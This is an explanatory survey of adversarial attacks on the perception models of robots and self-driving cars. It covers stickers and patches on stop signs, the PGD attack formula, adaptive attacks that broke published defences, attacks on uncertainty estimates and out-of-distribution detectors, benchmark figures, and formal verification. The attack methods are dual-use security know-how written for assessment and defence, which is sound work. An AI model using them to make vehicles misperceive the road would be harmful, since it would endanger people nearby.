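# Adversarial robustness of embodied perception models and its role in assessing trustworthiness

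## Perception in robots and vehicles, and why attacks on it matter for trust

Embodied AI systems, such as robots, drones and self-driving cars, have a physical body that they use to sense and act in the world. Each relies on a perception model, the learned component that turns sensor data into objects, distances or a description of the scene. Most perception models today are neural networks, which learn to tell a stop sign from a billboard by training on large sets of examples rather than follow rules written by an engineer. These models can score very well on tests and still fail on inputs designed to make them fail. Adversarial robustness is the ability to withstand such inputs.

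These failures matter more in a machine that moves. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in embodied AI, notes that a perception model that is harmless in a purely digital setting can be hazardous once it drives motors, because physical motion can amplify an error before anything corrects it. The failures also matter to the people who decide whether the machine may go into service, because they rely largely on test results, and an attacker can look for inputs that the tests left out.

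### From the stop sign to the brakes

As a car approaches a stop sign, its camera turns the scene into a grid of pixel values many times a second. A perception model called an object detector draws a box around anything it recognises in each frame and gives the box a label and a confidence value. Tracking software links the boxes from frame to frame, so a sign that goes undetected in one frame stays in the car's record of the road. Other components work out where the car is and where nearby road users are heading. A planner then chooses an action, in this case stopping at the line, and a controller applies the brakes.

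In *SoK*, a survey of 53 papers on the security of driving AI, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) describe this division into modules as the most common in industry, partly because engineers can debug it and hard-code safety rules into it. Developers have since merged more of the steps into single learned models, which still take in sensor data and output a driving decision.

An attacker can interfere with perception at several points. The easiest target is the road sign itself, which is unguarded and can be altered with a sticker or poster. The attacker can also project a pattern onto the sign or put something else in the camera's view. In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), pedestrians carry printed patches designed to make a car detect a nonexistent stop sign when the pedestrians walk close together. Other attacks target the sensors, for example by firing laser pulses at a LiDAR (a device that measures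 distance by timing reflected laser light) or sending false GPS signals. An attacker with access to the vehicle's electronics can alter the camera data before it reaches the detector. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 500 papers, includes one such method. Break-ins to the car's software and internal network fall under ordinary computer security.

*AdROD* (2026), which proposes a defence for driving systems, counts an attack as successful if the detector predicts no box overlapping the object, gives the box the wrong label, or places the box poorly. None of these errors alone determines what the car will do. In a road trial in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a test vehicle drove towards a printed adversarial stop sign from 50 metres away. The pattern fooled the object detector at 25 and 20 metres, but a second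 model on the vehicle, which marks out objects pixel by pixel, still found the sign at both distances. Whether a car in that position runs the sign depends on what it detected earlier, how long the tracker keeps a lost object, and whether the system compares the two models' outputs. Shen and colleagues call the difference between fooling a component and fooling the whole vehicle a "semantic gap". This gap can help the defender. In *Dynamic Deception*, several patterns produced a high rate of false stop signs, but the car kept driving.

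### The terms of an attack

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered or arranged on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), who in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* framed the search for one as an optimisation problem. Write x for an image, f(x) for the label that the model assigns to it, and r for a change to the pixel values. For a wrong label l of the attacker's choosing, the task is to

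minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l,

with every pixel of x + r still inside its permitted range. The quantity ‖r‖₂ is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change, so the search looks for the nearest image to which the model gives the wrong label. An attacker who does not care which mistake the model makes has an easier task, since any label other than the true one will do.

Later work often limits the size of the change in advance and measures how much damage an attack can do within that limit, which is called the perturbation budget and usually written ε. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) used pixel values from 0 to 255 and let no pixel change by more than ε. They report that up to ε = 16, people see the change as slight noise, if they notice it at all. A per-pixel budget suits an image file, but on a street it is more natural to limit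 the area that changes. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) designed stickers for a stop sign that could differ sharply from the sign's colours but had to stay within chosen patches of its surface. A robustness figure for small changes to every pixel therefore does not apply to large changes in a few places.

The budget is one part of a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) divides the attacker's knowledge into the training data, the input features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. A white-box attacker has all of these. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals, but can often submit inputs and observe the outputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025),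 the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reports that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 such queries.

An attacker without query access to a model can try a transfer attack, which uses an adversarial example prepared on a different model. Szegedy and colleagues found that this works, but unevenly. When they built examples against one small classifier of handwritten digits and tested them on others, the error rate ranged from 2% to 87% depending on the pair of models.

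Testers assume white-box access even for a commercial car because it approximates the worst case, and Eykholt and colleagues add that an attacker could reconstruct a close copy of the car's model by reverse engineering. *AdROD* uses two settings that differ in what the attacker knows. In the weak setting, the attacker prepares the pattern against an undefended model, while in the strong setting, the attacker knows the whole defence except the random noise it draws while running. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack, so the weak setting alone does not test a defence against one. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of defences that were published on the basis of weak tests and then broken by stronger attacks.

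The remaining distinction is between digital attacks, which edit the data file, and physical attacks, which work through the world or the sensor. Kurakin and colleagues tested a case in between by printing altered images on an office printer, photographing the pages with a phone and passing the photographs to an image classifier. With the budget at 16, a crude one-step method cut accuracy to 36.3% on the image files and 36.4% on the photographs, where clean images scored 79.8%. A more refined method cut accuracy to 1.0% on the files but only to 60.0% on the photographs, where clean images scored 71.1%. Each figure comes from only 102 images, but the attack that was stronger on the files was much weaker on the photographs, so a digital result is a poor guide to physical danger and may overstate or understate it.

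### Early history

By 2004, researchers had tricked the linear classifiers in spam filters. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues and a group led by Battista Biggio independently showed that neural networks had the same weakness and gave an effective way to exploit it. Physical attacks followed in 2016, using printed images (Kurakin and colleagues) and patterned spectacle frames that fooled face recognition. In 2017, Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers resembling graffiti on a stop sign, which made a classifier assign a wrong label of their choosing in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) objected in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* that the classifier had received neat crops of the sign, whereas a car needs a detector that must first find the sign in a whole scene.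 They ran two standard detectors on the same images and videos, and both found the altered signs about as well as real ones. However, Shen and colleagues list two successful physical attacks on camera-based detectors in 2018.

### Failures that nobody chose

Fog, motion blur, low sun and odd viewpoints also cause perception models to fail. Natural robustness means keeping performance under changes like these, which nobody designed. An early experiment by Szegedy and colleagues suggests that it is a poor stand-in for adversarial robustness. They added random noise to images of handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and a classifier still got 51% right. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large brought accuracy to 0%. They proposed that adversarial examples sit in small "pockets" of the space of possible images, which random sampling around an image will rarely hit but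 a directed search finds easily.

Adversarial examples lie close to ordinary images, yet accurate models rarely encounter them. The usual explanation is that such inputs, taken together, have very low probability among the images that cameras normally record. Lu and colleagues pointed out that a test set drawn from normal driving will therefore contain almost none of them, however large it is.

A perception failure counts as natural or adversarial because of its cause, not the appearance of the input. Feng and colleagues observe that a hostile laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can trigger the same failure, though security engineers would class the first as a deliberate act and safety engineers would class the second as a random fault. Attackers can also use ordinary-looking damage. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages, in which the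 people evading it had used cropping, masking and blurring rather than optimisation. Natural and adversarial problems can also coincide, since an attacker can wait for fog. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) includes simulated drives in which the car meets a stop sign with altered contrast, texture and colour, first in clear weather and then in severe glare or in dense fog with the sun 10 degrees above the horizon.

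A backdoor is a flaw that an attacker plants during training, typically by adding doctored examples to the data, so that the finished model misbehaves whenever a certain pattern appears. The attacker must influence both the training data and what the camera later records. Backdoors are therefore chiefly a question of who handled the data and the model. They fall outside the subject here, which is how a model performs on hostile input when nobody has tampered with its training.

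### What a test result is worth to an assessor

A decision about whether a robot or vehicle is fit for use can take several forms. A certificate is a formal statement by an authority that a system meets stated requirements for a stated use. Certification evidence is anything that supports this statement, such as a test report, a proof or a record of past operation. Developers of safety-critical systems commonly arrange this evidence into an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe. A maturity level is a step on an ordered scale, which a system reaches by showing the evidence that the step requires. In Steinmetz's *Trust Maturity Model for AI Systems*, for example, robustness rises from "not considered" to "continuous testing". A trust score combines several assessed properties into a single number. "Certified robustness" refers to a mathematical proof that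 no change to the input within a stated limit can alter a model's output, and it doesn't require a certificate from an authority.

All of these draw on test results, which are usually interpreted on the assumption that future inputs will resemble the test sample. Suppose a detector finds the stop sign in 9,990 of 10,000 test images. If the images fairly represent the roads where the car will drive, an engineer can estimate how often the detector will miss a sign in ordinary traffic. That estimate does not cover attacks, because an attacker can choose inputs unlike the sample and needs only one reproducible failure, which might not appear even in a million test images. Eykholt and colleagues used stickers to fool a classifier in every laboratory image, a weakness that its 91% score on the regular test set had not revealed.

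Better engineering has not removed the underlying weakness. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) argued that the early findings suggested models with excellent test scores were still not learning the concepts that make a label correct. More than a decade later, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) was still developing a theory of why convolutional networks, a standard family of image models, are so easily misled.

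Testing with deliberate attacks helps, but a successful attack is stronger evidence than an unsuccessful one. A success shows that the system can fail under the conditions of the trial, whereas an unsuccessful attack shows only that a particular team, with a particular method and budget, did not find a failure that the next team may find. Tests cover inputs that somebody sampled or thought to try, and an attacker can choose a different input afterwards. Evidence on how much an assessor can rely on these results comes from attacks on image files, mathematical proofs, physical trials on sensors, tests of complete driving systems and robots, and the record of cars already on sale.

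## Measuring robustness by attacking a model with altered images

Altering image files is the cheapest way to look for failures that an ordinary test set misses, because it requires no printer, sensor or vehicle. This is partly why so much of the research starts here. A tester takes labelled images, changes each one within a fixed limit, and counts how many the model still gets right. In *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri reviewed 237 papers, 158 on vision models in general and 79 on autonomous systems.

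### How an attack searches for an error

Most current tests look for the most damaging change within a fixed budget. They measure damage by the loss, a number that is low when the model gives the correct label a high probability and high when it does not. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's parameters. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and raises the loss by adjusting the image. Write x for the image, y for its correct label, f for the model, L for the loss and δ for the change. The attacker's problem is to

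maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε,

where ε is the perturbation budget and p indicates how the tester measures the size of the change.

Nobody can try every possible change, so attackers use a guided search. The most common is projected gradient descent (PGD), which climbs the loss here despite its name. The search starts from the original image, usually with a little random noise added. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which shows for each pixel value whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. Every pixel value then moves by a small fixed amount in the direction that raises it. If a value has strayed further from the original than the budget allows, the attacker moves it back to the limit, a correction known as projection. The attacker then computes a new gradient and repeats the cycle, often 20 to 100 times. Yu, Feng and colleagues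 (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, write one cycle as

xₜ₊₁ = P(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(f(xₜ), y))),

where α is the size of the step and P is the projection. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size ε. It is the crude one-step method that Kurakin and colleagues used in their experiment with printed images.

The choice of p determines which changes the attacker may make. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the size of a change is the largest change to any single pixel value, so the attacker can alter every pixel slightly. Under the ℓ₂ norm, the size is the Euclidean length of the change, so the attacker can make large changes in a few places or small changes in many. The ℓ₀ norm counts the altered pixels and does not limit how much each one changes, so it is the closest of the three to a sticker.

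Most published results use two sets of photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has colour images, 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as cat and truck, while ImageNet has larger images in 1,000 classes. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the usual budgets are 8/255 (ℓ∞) or 0.5 (ℓ₂) for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 (ℓ∞) for ImageNet. Changing all 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces an ℓ₂ change of 1.74, far above the ℓ₂ budget. Changing one value by 0.5 stays within the ℓ₂ budget but exceeds the ℓ∞ one. Each budget therefore allows attacks that the other forbids, so a good score under one norm does not imply a good score under another. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten defended CIFAR-10 models and reports an average "multi-norm worst-case gap" of 23.5 percentage points.

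### What the percentages count

Clean accuracy is the share of test images that a model labels correctly without an attack. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that it labels correctly under attack, counting those it mislabeled before the attack as part of the total. HEART, a software library for testing models against attacks, uses "robust performance" for this measure and "adversarial performance" for a score over only the initially correct images. The attack success rate is usually the share of initially correct images that the attack turns into errors, but some authors divide by all images, so the rate is hard to interpret unless the denominator is given.

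Suppose a model labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly. Attack A makes the model mislabel 360 of those, and attack B makes it mislabel 300. Some images are mislabeled under both attacks, so the two attacks together affect 450 different images.

| | Images broken | Robust accuracy (of 1,000) | Accuracy on initially correct images (of 900) | Attack success rate (of 900) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 360 | 54% | 60% | 40% |
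| Attack B | 300 | 60% | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Worst case per image | 450 | 45% | 50% | 50% |

A test report that gives "60% accuracy under attack" could mean the robust accuracy under attack B or the accuracy on initially correct images under attack A. The bottom row is the most relevant to security because an attacker can use whichever method works on a given image. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports this worst case alongside the individual attacks. One defended CIFAR-10 model had a clean accuracy of 86.36%, which fell to 60.44% under the one-step attack, 52.70% under 20 steps of PGD and 51.07% under 100 steps. Accuracy was 49.73% when an image counted as correct only if the model classified it correctly under every attack tried.

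Object detectors need a different measure because one image can contain many objects, and the model must locate each one as well as label it. Testers usually use mean average precision (mAP). For each class, they match predicted boxes to true boxes by overlap and calculate a score that reflects both how many objects the detector finds and how many of its boxes are correct. The mAP is the mean of these scores over all classes, and testers commonly report an attack's effect as the drop in mAP.

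That average can hide a dangerous failure. If a detector covers 80 classes and an attack cuts its score for stop signs from 60% to zero without affecting the other classes, mAP falls by only 0.75 points. HEART's documentation also lists separate measures for detections that disappear, detections of objects that aren't there, and objects that get the wrong label. It recommends reporting how performance changes with the attacker's effort, such as the size of the change to the image or the number of queries.

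### Why true robustness may be lower

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) defines robust accuracy as the share of test images for which no successful change exists within the budget. A failed attack doesn't prove that no such change exists, because the search may have missed one. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy on those images. In the worked example, the true figure is at most 45%, and a third attack could lower that bound.

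Only a proof can give a lower bound on a model's robust accuracy. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, includes one small network for which a proof guarantees that 32.24% of the test images will be classified correctly under any allowed alteration, while 32.64% are still classified correctly after the attacks tried. Its true robust accuracy must lie between those two figures, but its accuracy on unaltered images is only 44.73%.

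A search can also fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. PGD relies on the gradient, and some defences make the gradient uninformative, for instance by adding randomness or a processing step that blocks it. Researchers call this gradient masking or obfuscated gradients. The adversarial examples still exist, but the usual search no longer finds them, so the model's score overstates its robustness.

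### Defences that adaptive attacks broke

The remedy is an adaptive attack. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes how researchers used such attacks against published defences. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. A later study found that seven of nine defences accepted at a major machine learning conference in 2018 relied on obfuscated gradients, and bypassed all seven. Another study examined thirteen defences published between 2018 and 2020 and broke all of them.

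Yu and colleagues give a recent example of a defence that exploits the attacker's objective. It adds a "dummy" output for every class, so a ten-class model has twenty outputs. Training steers ordinary pictures of cats towards "cat" and adversarially altered ones towards "dummy cat", and the system reports both as "cat". A standard attack pushes down the score for "cat", but the easiest score to raise in its place is "dummy cat", so the system still gives the correct answer. Under AutoAttack, the field's standard set of attacks, the defence had 58.61% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. When Yu and colleagues changed the objective to push down both outputs at once, robust accuracy fell to 29.52% with the same budget.

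Measured robustness also depended on the effort put into the attack. Against one version of the defence, their attack left 35.60% robust accuracy after 100 iterations. An attack that ran for 1,000 iterations and also aimed at particular wrong labels left 26.42%.

Attackers who see only a model's output scores can also adapt to a defence. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) shows that adaptive attacks can bypass a leading defence that modifies those scores to mislead the attacker's search for an image that fools the model. According to the paper, researchers have largely neglected adaptive attacks in the black-box setting.

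Papers that propose defences now often include adaptive attacks. *DIGN* (2026), which proposes a defence based on random noise, reports about 76% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against two such attacks. One replaces the step that obstructs the gradient with a simple stand-in. The other makes up to 5,000 queries per image and averages 20 random predictions for each query to cancel out the noise. These results are better evidence than a score against ordinary PGD. However, the gradient-based attack ran for only 20 steps without a random start, and the defence's designers chose both attacks, so an outside team may still lower the figure.

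### AutoAttack and the leaderboard

Adaptive attacks take time to design, and two teams attacking the same defence may get very different results. AutoAttack offers a common standard. It combines four attacks, some using gradients and others using only the model's outputs, and has no settings for the tester to tune. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) reports that a large study using AutoAttack produced stronger evaluations than those in the original publications in almost every case.

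The leaderboard uses AutoAttack, and its maintainers also accept results from adaptive attacks. For each model, they list the AutoAttack score and the lowest robust accuracy anyone has demonstrated. They consider only certain kinds of model, because a standard attack cannot accurately measure the robustness of every kind. The table gives selected entries as of April 2026 for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

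| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Lowest known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no defence | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| k-Winners-Take-All, 2020 | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |
| Stable Neural ODE, 2021 | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse, 2024 | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Top-ranked model, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |

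Robust accuracy has risen by almost 30 points since 2018, but the best model still fails on more than a quarter of the images, under changes that people would see as slight noise at most. Results are weaker on harder tasks such as CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The leading CIFAR-100 model on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 42.66% and a clean accuracy of 75.22%.

The table also shows that a standard attack can overestimate robustness. MeanSparse would rank first on AutoAttack alone, but an adaptive attack moved it to second. The 2021 defence lost seven points when testers added a transfer attack, which used examples prepared on the model its designers had built it from.

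Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for the slow progress. They took the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to one class and estimated its dimension, the number of independent directions in which it extends. For an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the estimate was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, whereas natural photographs of one class vary in roughly 10 to 20 directions. A set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to almost any image, so a small change to the image is enough to move it into the set. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had sets with fewer dimensions, as this account predicts, but even the most robust networks had sets with far more dimensions than natural photographs. The evidence is a correlation supported by a simplified mathematical model, so it does not prove that reducing the dimension would solve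 the problem.

### Adversarial training and what it costs

The top-ranked models mostly rely on adversarial training, which uses attacks to teach the model. At each step, the developer runs an attack such as PGD on the current model and then adjusts the parameters so that the model labels the altered images correctly. With θ for the parameters, the aim is to

minimise over θ the average of [max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε].

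The inner part is the attacker's search for altered images that cause errors, and the outer part is ordinary training on those images. Because training keeps changing the model's parameters, the developer must repeat the attacks throughout. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) identifies the computation these repeated attacks require as an obstacle to training larger models. Data requirements have also grown. The top-ranked CIFAR-10 model used 300 million additional synthetic images.

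Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy too. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended models from RobustBench with ordinarily trained models. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model reached 99.5% clean accuracy, about six points above the most robust models, but some of that gap comes from differences in architecture. Against ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture, the average loss ranged from 3.5 points on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ₂ budget to 17.5 points on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, where Bunzel could match every architecture directly, it was 8.5 points. Only two of the defended models beat their matched baseline, by 0.4 points each.

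Developers can reduce this loss of clean accuracy by combining a robust classifier with an ordinary one. One such combination on RobustBench has 95.23% clean accuracy and 68.06% robust accuracy, which is several points below the leader's robust accuracy.

Clean accuracy also matters for a vehicle's safety, because nearly every frame it processes is free of attack. A model that is much better under attack but slightly worse otherwise could therefore make more errors over its working life. The protection from adversarial training is also narrow, since *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes that it does not transfer across threat models.

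### Attacks on a model's confidence

A perception model that makes mistakes could still be useful if it warned when it was likely to be wrong. A robot could then slow down or ask a person for help. Some proposed measures of trust therefore use the model's estimate of its uncertainty. The simplest estimate is the probability the model assigns to its chosen label. Deep ensembles compare the outputs of several trained networks, while Monte Carlo dropout compares the outputs of one network run several times with random parts switched off.

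Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, designed an attack that makes a model less confident when it is right and more confident when it is wrong, without changing any predicted label. They tested it on an ImageNet classifier with an accuracy of 77.67%, changing pixel values by at most 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy did not change, so monitoring accuracy alone would not have revealed the attack. But a user who accepted only the 20% of predictions with the highest confidence would have received almost entirely wrong answers.

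Galil and El-Yaniv also averaged the error rate among accepted predictions over every possible confidence threshold. For the same classifier, this average rose from 6.9% to 55.3% when the attacker had full access to the model, and to 18.5% when the attacker had to prepare the changes on other models. They also attacked SelectiveNet, a design that learns to reject doubtful inputs. One version's error rate on the images it accepted rose from 0.67% to 8.29%. Standard adversarial training gave no significant protection. The attack's practical weakness is that the attacker needs to know, or guess well, which predictions are wrong.

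Uncertainty has also failed for detecting adversarial examples. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) describes a dropout-based detector that caught 96% of adversarial CIFAR-10 images with a 1% false alarm rate. An adaptive attack later evaded it 98% of the time, though it needed unusually large changes to the images.

In their own experiments, Ledda and colleagues attacked only the uncertainty estimate, whether or not the prediction was correct. They mixed 600 images from CIFAR-10, on which they had trained the models, with 900 images from CIFAR-100. Without an attack, the uncertainty estimates helped separate the two groups. As the attack budget grew, the systems began to reject the familiar images before the unfamiliar ones. Of the methods they tried, deep ensembles were the least robust and dropout the most. Galil and El-Yaniv found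 that ensembles were more robust than a single network, and that larger ensembles were more robust than smaller ones. The findings are compatible because the two studies compared ensembles with different alternatives, but they give an assessor little reason to treat agreement among networks as a safeguard.

Out-of-distribution detectors flag inputs unlike the training data. *HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) gives the example of a car that should slow down when its camera picks up fog. An attacker could make the foggy image look familiar to the detector, so that the car doesn't slow down, or make a normal image look unfamiliar, so that the system rejects it.

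Testers often score these detectors by AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen unfamiliar image a higher warning score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect detector scores 100%, and random guessing scores 50%. *Perturb-and-Compare Approach for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples in Constrained Access Environments* (2024) tested a common detector that uses the spread of the model's output probabilities, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. AUROC was 89.88% without an attack, 13.77% when the attacker altered the unfamiliar images, and 2.68% when the attacker altered both groups. At 2.68%, the detector gave the familiar image the higher warning score in almost every pair. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) points out that the usual comparisons of such detectors leave out adversarial examples. A strong result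 in those comparisons would therefore not reveal this weakness.

Some newer methods do better. Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained a detector against attacks in both directions, and its average AUROC under attack was 7.07 points higher than that of the next best method. *Report on adversarial, context-aware and anomaly detection techniques* (Pikoulis, Mavrokefalidis and Lalos, 2026) describes a different method from the EU-funded GuardAI project. It alters each input in ways that should not affect the label and reports lower confidence if the resulting outputs conflict. Under strong PGD attacks on handwritten digits, a standard uncertainty method accepted more than 60 to 70% of the altered images, while the project's method accepted fewer than 20%. The reported tests used PGD, the one-step attack and random pixel noise, none of which targets the conflict measure, so the result does not yet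 show how the method would fare against an adaptive attack.

*AdROD* does include a test of that kind. The defence generates several versions of an object detector and treats disagreement between them as a sign that someone may be hiding an object. In the test, the attacker tried to hide an object while making the versions agree. This did not strengthen the attack, because the two aims conflicted and made the search harder. This result is more encouraging than one from a test against an unaware attacker, although it applies to one defence and one kind of patch.

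### Using these scores in an assessment

A successful attack on image files shows that a weakness exists. Robust accuracy lets developers compare models tested on the same images with the same budget and attack, but rankings based on small differences can be unreliable. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) ran 100 steps of PGD and then AutoAttack on the same 1,000 ImageNet images. One convolutional network had higher robust accuracy than a smaller transformer under PGD (48.4% to 46.0%) but lower under AutoAttack (42.4% to 43.1%). The second gap is seven images, too few to support a ranking.

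Tests of robust accuracy attack every image. They do not measure how often attacks will happen or what the vehicle would do after an error, so robust accuracy does not give the probability that a vehicle will fail in service. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues note that static benchmarks rarely capture the effects of an attack on safety.

The scores also leave physical attacks largely untested, because these are subject to different limits from edits to an image file. An assessor can't use the top-ranked model's 73.71% to estimate how well that model would perform when a sign has a sticker on it.

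## Mathematical guarantees and what they cover

For a particular image and perturbation budget, a proof can settle what a failed attack leaves open, because it covers every allowed change, including those that nobody has thought to try. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, define the property that most of these proofs establish, which is called local robustness. A model F is locally robust at an image x if

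F(x′) = F(x) for every image x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε.

A method "certifies" an image when it proves this property for that image. Certified accuracy is the share of all test images that the model labels correctly and the method certifies. It gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, which attacks cannot do.

### Proving a bound on a network's output

A neural network mostly computes weighted sums and applies a simple function to each one, such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative numbers into zero. Interval bound propagation carries ranges of values through these steps instead of single values.

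Suppose a unit computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and an attacker can set x₁ anywhere in [0.5, 0.7] and x₂ anywhere in [0.1, 0.3]. The difference is smallest at 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 and largest at 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. ReLU leaves positive values unchanged, so the output also lies in [0.2, 0.6]. Two subtractions are therefore enough to prove that the output is positive for all of the infinitely many inputs the attacker could choose.

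A verifier, a program that searches for such proofs, does the same with a classifier's scores. It bounds the correct label's score minus each other label's score. If all these differences are positive for every allowed image, no allowed change can alter the label.

Intervals take little computation but are often too wide. Suppose the next unit computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − x₁. Within the ranges above, the first term always equals x₁ − x₂, so the result is −x₂ and lies in [−0.3, −0.1]. Interval arithmetic treats the two appearances of x₁ as unrelated and gives [−0.5, 0.1]. A verifier using this wider interval could not prove that the result is negative, even though it is. In a deep network, the excess width builds up from layer to layer.

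The verifier α,β-CROWN reduces the problem by bounding each unit's output between two linear functions of the inputs, which lets repeated terms cancel. Straight lines fit ReLU loosely when a unit's input could be either positive or negative, because ReLU bends at zero. The tool first adjusts the slopes of the lines to tighten the final bound. If the bound is still too loose, it splits the unit's input into a positive case and a negative case and bounds each separately. This procedure, called branch and bound, continues until every case is proved, a counterexample is found, or time runs out.

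A sound verifier certifies an image only if the model is robust at that image. A complete verifier also finds an adversarial example whenever no proof of robustness exists. Mangal and colleagues note that complete verification is NP-complete for deep networks, so the running time of every known method can increase very steeply as networks grow.

### What verifiers can prove in practice

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) compares these tools every year on hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in 2025. Eleven teams submitted tools in 2026. Each test case consists of a network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit.

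*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the 2026 results. α,β-CROWN came first, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some benchmarks that involve images.

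| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ImageNet classifier | 138 million | Same label when between one and all pixels change | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Residual network, 200 classes | 3.6 million | Same label under small changes to all pixels | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Two small vision transformers | about 70,000 | Same label when pixels change by up to 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
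| Simplified YOLO object detector | much reduced | At least one box still finds the object | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Indoor object classifiers | 0.5 to 7.4 million | Same label after a tiny camera movement | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic sign classifiers with binary weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Same label when pixels change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The VGG-16 results show that verifiers can handle a large network, but the benchmark has only 18 cases, and in some of them the attacker may change just one pixel. The transformers have a tiny fraction of VGG-16's parameters, yet 77 of their cases remain unresolved, partly because their internal operations are harder to bound than ReLU. For several benchmarks, the designers removed images that a simple method could certify, so the shares in the table are not certified accuracies.

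The traffic sign result is the most discouraging for driving. Two of the three classifiers label more than 95% of German test signs correctly, yet α,β-CROWN proved robustness in none of the cases and found counterexamples in 80%. The benchmark uses only three images per classifier, too few to estimate how common such failures are across a full test set.

The detector result is more encouraging, but the task is much easier than the one a car faces. The designers replaced the main part of YOLOv2, a well-known detector, with a far smaller network, and the input is only 52 pixels square. The property also covers only missed objects, so the detector passes if at least one box still finds the object, even if it reports other objects that do not exist.

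To measure certified accuracy, a tester has to run the verifier on a whole test set. Ladner and colleagues report such figures for six classifiers trained using the computed bounds, which made the networks easier to verify. With a budget of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the best had 83.54% clean accuracy and 66.04% certified accuracy. With the usual budget of 8/255, the best certified accuracy was 35.49%, for a network with 57.19% clean accuracy. The verifier reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per image on another 1.34% of the images, so the network's true robust accuracy lies between 35.49% and 36.83%.

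This guarantee is unusually precise, but requiring a proof of this kind means accepting clean accuracy about 36 points lower than that of the top model on RobustBench.

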